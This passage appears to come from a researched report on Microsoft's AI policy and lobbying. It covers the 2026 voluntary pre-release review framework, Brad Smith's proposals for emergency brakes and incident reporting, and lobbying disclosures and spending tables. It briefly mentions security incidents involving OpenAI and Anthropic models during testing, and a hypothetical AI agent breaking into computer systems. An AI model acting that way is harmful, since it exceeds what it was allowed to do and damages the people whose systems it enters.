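An executive order in early June had already told officials to set up a voluntary procedure by 1 August for reviewing models before release. It explicitly avoided a formal licensing system. A few days after the deadline, the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to go over the completed framework, according to The Information. Developers could submit models to the government before releasing them to partners or the public. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, was to host the meeting.

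A shared procedure addresses part of Smith's complaint, because companies no longer have to guess how to approach the government. The harder cases are those in which a developer declines to take part or officials dislike what they find. A voluntary scheme gives the government no new power in either case, so it would have to rely on persuasion or export controls. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models again.

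No account of Microsoft's part in drafting the framework has turned up, but the company was already cooperating with government testers. On 5 May 2026 its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, announced work on evaluating AI with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body within NIST, and with Britain's AI Security Institute, in a post listed in Microsoft's *Responsible AI*. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* presents such partnerships as a way to strengthen the company's own evaluations. They let government experts examine models but not decide whether the company may release them.

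### Access to Trump and its limits

Microsoft's leaders had direct access to Trump throughout this period. In January 2025, shortly before the inauguration, Nadella and Smith had lunch with him at Mar-a-Lago, his club in Florida. On 4 September 2025, the White House held a meeting on AI education, and that evening Nadella attended its dinner for technology executives. In a post Microsoft published the same day, Smith and Ryan Roslansky, the chief executive of its subsidiary LinkedIn, described new commitments to the White House to help teachers, students and job seekers learn to use AI.

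Those commitments suited both Microsoft and the administration. Smith had told the Senate in May that training was the key to spreading AI through the economy, and had praised Trump's order on AI education. Unlike the voluntary commitments of 2023, which concerned the safety of Microsoft's models, these concerned people's skills.

Despite the company's good relations with Trump, he called for Monaco's dismissal later that month. In October 2026, the Labor Department suspended Microsoft from a programme for foreign workers. Neither dispute was about AI law, but government affairs departments ordinarily handle such disputes, and Humphries's remit includes immigration.

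### Smith's proposals of October 2026 and the bills in Congress

Smith became more specific in a BBC podcast released on 11 October 2026. He said that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI, and that the technology was moving "faster than the speed of safety". *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes the three measures he discussed.

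Smith's first measure was an emergency brake for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. He wanted brakes both at the companies running the models and in the underlying cloud systems, much as Microsoft had proposed in 2023. Leong (2026) reports in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* that Nadella also called for an emergency brake.

He also wanted a legal duty to report incidents. If an AI agent broke into someone's computer systems, the victim would have to be told, as already happens after a data breach. The proposal responded to recent security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing, which had increased the pressure for regulation, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported.

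Smith considered government evaluation of frontier models before release the most important measure. It is slightly unclear whether he wants the government to sign off on models. The summary above Constantin's article says that he does, but the article itself describes the question as "whether" evaluators should sign off. He pointed out that governments already inspect milk and certify passenger aircraft. Compulsory sign-off would amount to a licence to release a model, and would be hard to reconcile with his May 2025 warning against pre-approval.

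Smith called voluntary pledges a good step but no longer enough. He thought Britain was best placed to lead on global rules because its AI Security Institute had the strongest technical ability to test models. He said people in Washington view London differently from Brussels, which he considered an advantage. Two days after the podcast came out, he told reporters in Dublin that industry and governments must "act with urgency" to create safety standards.

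None of this is a position on a particular bill. Searches found no public statement by Microsoft for or against any of the AI bills before Congress in late 2026, including Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. The lack of a clear answer matters because the testing bill seems to fit Smith's interest in government evaluation.

Microsoft does comment on other legislation. On 31 August 2026, Smith published a post welcoming the House's passage of limits on secret surveillance.

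The table compares what Microsoft and its executives said in public in each year.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Supported licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them | Smith warned against "pre-approval requirements" | Smith raised government sign-off before release; no explicit call for licences found |
| Federal agency | Wanted a new agency to issue the licences | No statement found on a new agency; Smith supported a role for NIST in standards | No statement found on a new US agency |
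| Pre-release testing | Wanted internal and external tests as a condition of a licence | Smith wanted the federal government to lead on "pre-release reviews" | Smith said frontier models need assessment before release |
| State law | No statement found | Smith responded favourably to a ten-year pause or pre-emption; no company statement on the moratorium bill found | No statement found |

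## What the lobbying reports and spending figures show

Microsoft says little in public about particular AI bills, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires it to file quarterly reports that disclose some of what its lobbyists work on. Anyone can read these reports online.

### How to read a lobbying report

The form has one box for money, where a company with its own lobbyists enters a good-faith estimate of its lobbying spending that quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It then fills in a page for each general subject, identified by a three-letter code such as CPI for the computer industry or TAX for taxation. On each page it describes the issues and bills and names the lobbyists and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

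Companies don't have to say in their lobbying reports whether they supported or opposed a bill, and Microsoft doesn't. Legis1, a website that tracks lobbying, wrote that Microsoft's strategy in the third quarter of 2025 involved "backing" a patent bill and "opposing" restrictions in the Open App Markets Act. That may be right, but Legis1 can't have learned it from the reports.

The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2023), which Microsoft signed on 20 April that year, has 29 entries on its computer-industry page, two of them about AI. The same page names 14 lobbyists and 25 agencies and other executive bodies, including the Postal Service. The form doesn't link these names to particular issues, so outsiders can't tell which of the lobbyists discussed AI, or with whom.

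Smith, the executive who has done most to present Microsoft's AI policy to Congress, isn't listed as a lobbyist in that report or in the two later ones discussed below. The law generally counts employees as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying, and it doesn't count testimony at a public hearing as a lobbying contact.

### AI in the reports

The April 2023 report covers January to March, before Microsoft proposed its licensing regime. It has two AI entries, a general one on AI "including Facial Recognition" and one on the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), which Microsoft signed on 21 July 2025, lists more. The latest report found is the *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Microsoft signed on 20 July. All three reports include the general entry, and the table shows the main specific ones.

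| Bill or issue | What it does or would do | April 2023 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Make companies assess automated systems that take important decisions about people, such as on loans or jobs | Yes | No | No |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers and students access to computing power and data for AI | No | Yes | No |
| US AI Safety Institute | Give the federal testing body within NIST a basis in statute, and funding | No | Yes | No |
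| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Ban the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and make platforms remove them | No | Yes | No |
| NO FAKES Act | Give people control over AI copies of their voice and appearance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Department AI | No bill; covers the department's AI policy and its adoption of AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| GUARD Act | As introduced, ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot providers to check ages | No | No | Yes |

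Some of the changes have simple explanations. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025, so there was no longer a bill to lobby on, and the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute a few weeks later. It is less clear why the CREATE AI Act disappeared. Microsoft may have stopped lobbying on it or may now count it under a new entry that reads only "AI Legislation".

That new entry makes the 2026 report less informative than the previous one, because it could cover Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, pre-emption or almost anything else. Microsoft did name two other AI bills, the AI Fraud Accountability Act and the AI Ready Data Act. The second evidently concerns open data, and Smith had asked the Senate in 2025 for access to government data. Microsoft may well support it, but the report doesn't establish that. Microsoft is also lobbying on the GUARD Act, another Hawley and Blumenthal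 bill. Hawley had asked Smith in 2023 to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat, and the bill addresses much the same problem.

The July 2025 report covers the months when Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, part of the budget bill, H.R. 1. Microsoft listed H.R. 1 under taxation and mentioned only its "tax provisions". The general AI entry is broad enough to include the moratorium, so the report doesn't show whether Microsoft lobbied for it.

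Some of Microsoft's lobbying on AI was about selling it. The defence page in 2025 listed the Pentagon's adoption of AI alongside its purchases of a Microsoft-developed headset for soldiers. Legis1 also found that the company lobbied between July and September that year on the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, which would change how the Pentagon buys AI and cloud services.

Microsoft also seems to copy a lot of text from one quarter to the next. All three reports include the EU-US Privacy Shield, an agreement on data transfers that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. In July 2025 the company listed the NO FAKES Act under its bill number from the previous Congress. An entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone worked on the issue that quarter.

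All three reports have an entry for "Licensing, competition, trade, and government procurement", which Microsoft was already using before it proposed AI licences in 2023. Listed beside procurement, "licensing" most likely refers to software licences. The entry is not evidence that Microsoft lobbied for an AI licensing regime.

The reports also don't show how much of Humphries's time went to AI. Microsoft lists him under all 13 of its issue codes in each report, from immigration to transportation, where the only entry is funding for a high-speed railway in the Pacific Northwest. This makes sense because he leads the department, but seven colleagues were also listed under every code in 2023, and seven in 2025.

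### What Microsoft spent

Microsoft spent $10.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, 2% less than in 2024, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* by Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. No full-year total for 2023 has been found, but Axios' *Lobbying Q3 spending is heavy on AI* (2023) reported $2.3 million for the third quarter.

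The first-quarter figure for 2026 comes from Microsoft's filing, republished by the financial data company Quiver Quantitative (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives about $3 million for the second quarter. The other companies' 2026 figures come from Issue One, Tech Oversight (2026), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The 2024 row is estimated from the percentage changes that Issue One reported.

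| Period | Microsoft ($ million) | Meta | Google or Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 | No federal lobbyists yet | At least 0.05 |
| 2024 | About 10.3 | About 24 | About 15 | About 1.8 | None found |
| 2025 | 10.1 | 26.29 | 16.62 | 2.99 | None found |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.39 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 3.0 | 5.99 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.97 |
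| Third quarter of 2026 | None found | 5.9 | None found | None found | None found |

These figures aren't perfectly comparable. Issue One reports that Microsoft spent $2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, about $200,000 more than the company's own filing shows, perhaps because subsidiaries can file separately. Axios gives $2.9 million for Google in the same quarter, while the $4.1 million in the table is for its parent, Alphabet. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 23%, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the three total $4.4 million, so POGO must have counted differently.

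Microsoft's lobbying budget has been fairly steady, even as its position on licensing changed. The company reported spending $2.35 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative (2025), and $2.02 million in the third, according to Legis1. A Financial Times report on the first half of 2026, summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, also found that Microsoft was spending about as much as in earlier years. The AI developers have been catching up from almost nothing, and by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending about two-thirds as much as Microsoft.

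### Why there is no figure for AI

Microsoft spent $2,570,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 (Quiver Quantitative, 2025). That single total covered all 13 issue codes in its filing. AI appeared on at least two of the pages, alongside subjects such as health records, data breaches and quantum computing.

The tracking site congress.wiki divides each filing's total evenly among its issues. Splitting that quarter's total evenly by code would assign about $198,000 to each, so the railway would get as much as the whole computer-industry page, with its 38 entries. Any other division would be just as arbitrary, because the law doesn't require companies to break down the total.

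The same problem affects estimates for the whole industry. Bloomberg Government reported that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, with Microsoft among the leading spenders. But its analysis, described in *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), adds up lobbying firms' revenue from filings that mention AI, and some of that money paid for work on other issues.

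The consumer group Public Citizen found 60 people lobbying on AI for Microsoft in 2023, behind only the US Chamber of Commerce with 81 and the software company Intuit with 64. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* searched the filings for AI-related keywords and counted the lobbyists listed under the matching activities. The count would therefore include a Microsoft lobbyist who dealt only with health technology, because Microsoft's filing lists health technology and AI on the same page. Microsoft named 14 people on that page early in the year, so many of the 60 probably worked for outside firms.

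### What the total leaves out

Trade associations file their own lobbying reports. A company's reported total may include the part of its dues that pays for lobbying, but its report doesn't show which associations got the money or what they asked for. Public Citizen counted 33 AI lobbyists in 2023 for the Information Technology Industry Council, one of the groups whose boards Humphries has sat on. Microsoft discloses somewhat more than the form requires. *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process US* commits it to publishing a list of the associations it pays. The company also asks those that get at least $25,000 a year how much of the money went on lobbying or political contributions.

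The total also excludes all political donations and any lobbying in the states. Humphries's department handles state lobbying as well as federal. Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates or national parties, but they can set up a political action committee, which collects voluntary contributions from people such as employees and shareholders and passes them on.

Citation Needed, a publication that tracks political spending by technology companies, found that Microsoft and its executives contributed $2.3 million to 301 recipients in the 2026 election cycle. The committees that support Republican and Democratic Senate candidates each received $80,000. Smith gave $65,000 of the Republican committee's total and $50,000 of the Democratic committee's. The rest is listed under Microsoft's name, so it presumably came from the company's political action committee.

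Like every registered lobbyist, Humphries must file his own contribution reports twice a year, even if he has nothing to declare. The site congress.wiki lists him among the Microsoft lobbyists with such reports but gives no amounts, so the listing isn't evidence that he donated.

Companies may give unlimited amounts directly to a president's inauguration. Microsoft gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to press reports at the time. It later joined Alphabet, Apple and Meta in pledging money for Trump's White House ballroom, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Neither gift counts as lobbying under the 1995 Act.

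### Ties to Congress

Humphries used to work for two members of the House, Sanford Bishop and Richard Gephardt. Gephardt left Congress in 2005, but Bishop was still a member in July 2025 and sat on the Appropriations Committee, which decides how much money agencies get. Microsoft lists "Appropriations" among the issues in its lobbying reports, but there is no known evidence that Humphries lobbied Bishop. Humphries's known board seats are at think tanks, trade associations, a college and a diplomacy organisation, and none gives him a formal role in Congress.

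His staff have more direct experience with the committees that handle AI. According to Legis1, Jonathan Schwantes and Danyelle Solomon were lawyers for the Senate Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee held the 2023 hearing on licensing. Frank Cavaliere ran the staff of a Senate Commerce subcommittee, and Daniel Lerner worked for the Armed Services Committee, which writes the annual defence bill. In 2025 the company added RoseMarie Laughlin from the staff of the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor.

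Microsoft also hires outside firms. Legis1 (2025) named three it hired early that year, including Akin Gump, which had worked on AI for Microsoft before. Former senior congressional staff generally have to wait a year before lobbying their old colleagues, but their knowledge of the people and procedures is still useful after that.

### Whether access shapes the law

Critics argue that companies use money and personal connections to get meetings that other people can't, and that laws then reflect what the companies want. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives". Six companies, Microsoft among them, hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The next quarter they had 324, or about two for every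 three members of Congress.

Issue One's main example on AI is Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which it calls a moratorium. That overstates the order, in which Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Issue One's more detailed examples concern other companies. It reports that Meta tried to add legal immunity to a children's safety bill, and that the White House spared the heads of Meta and Alphabet from testifying to the Senate. These examples make the general argument more plausible, but they aren't evidence about Microsoft.

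Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO noted that companies' positions vary, and Microsoft's support for licences in 2023 doesn't fit his description. The moratorium on state AI laws also failed in the Senate despite the industry's spending. But lobbyists can also succeed by preventing a law, which is usually easier than passing one. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that lawmakers and lobbyists saw the lack of AI legislation as a sign that the industry's lobbying had worked.

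The industry replies that it mostly explains a difficult technology to people who want to understand it. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said of members of Congress, "They want to be educated." Humphries describes his own work similarly. The argument has some merit, because a legislator who doesn't know how developers train and test a model is likely to write a bad law about it.

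But teaching lawmakers is also a way to gain influence. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the Associated Press that briefings build trust because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote. His employer campaigns for AI safety, so companies aren't the only ones that use briefings this way, but they have far more lobbyists. Public Citizen found that 85% of those lobbying on AI in 2023 represented corporations or business groups. Universities also struggle to offer Congress an independent view, because they lack the computing power to keep up with the companies' research. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, compared the effort to trying to explain something to someone in the front row of a heavy metal concert.
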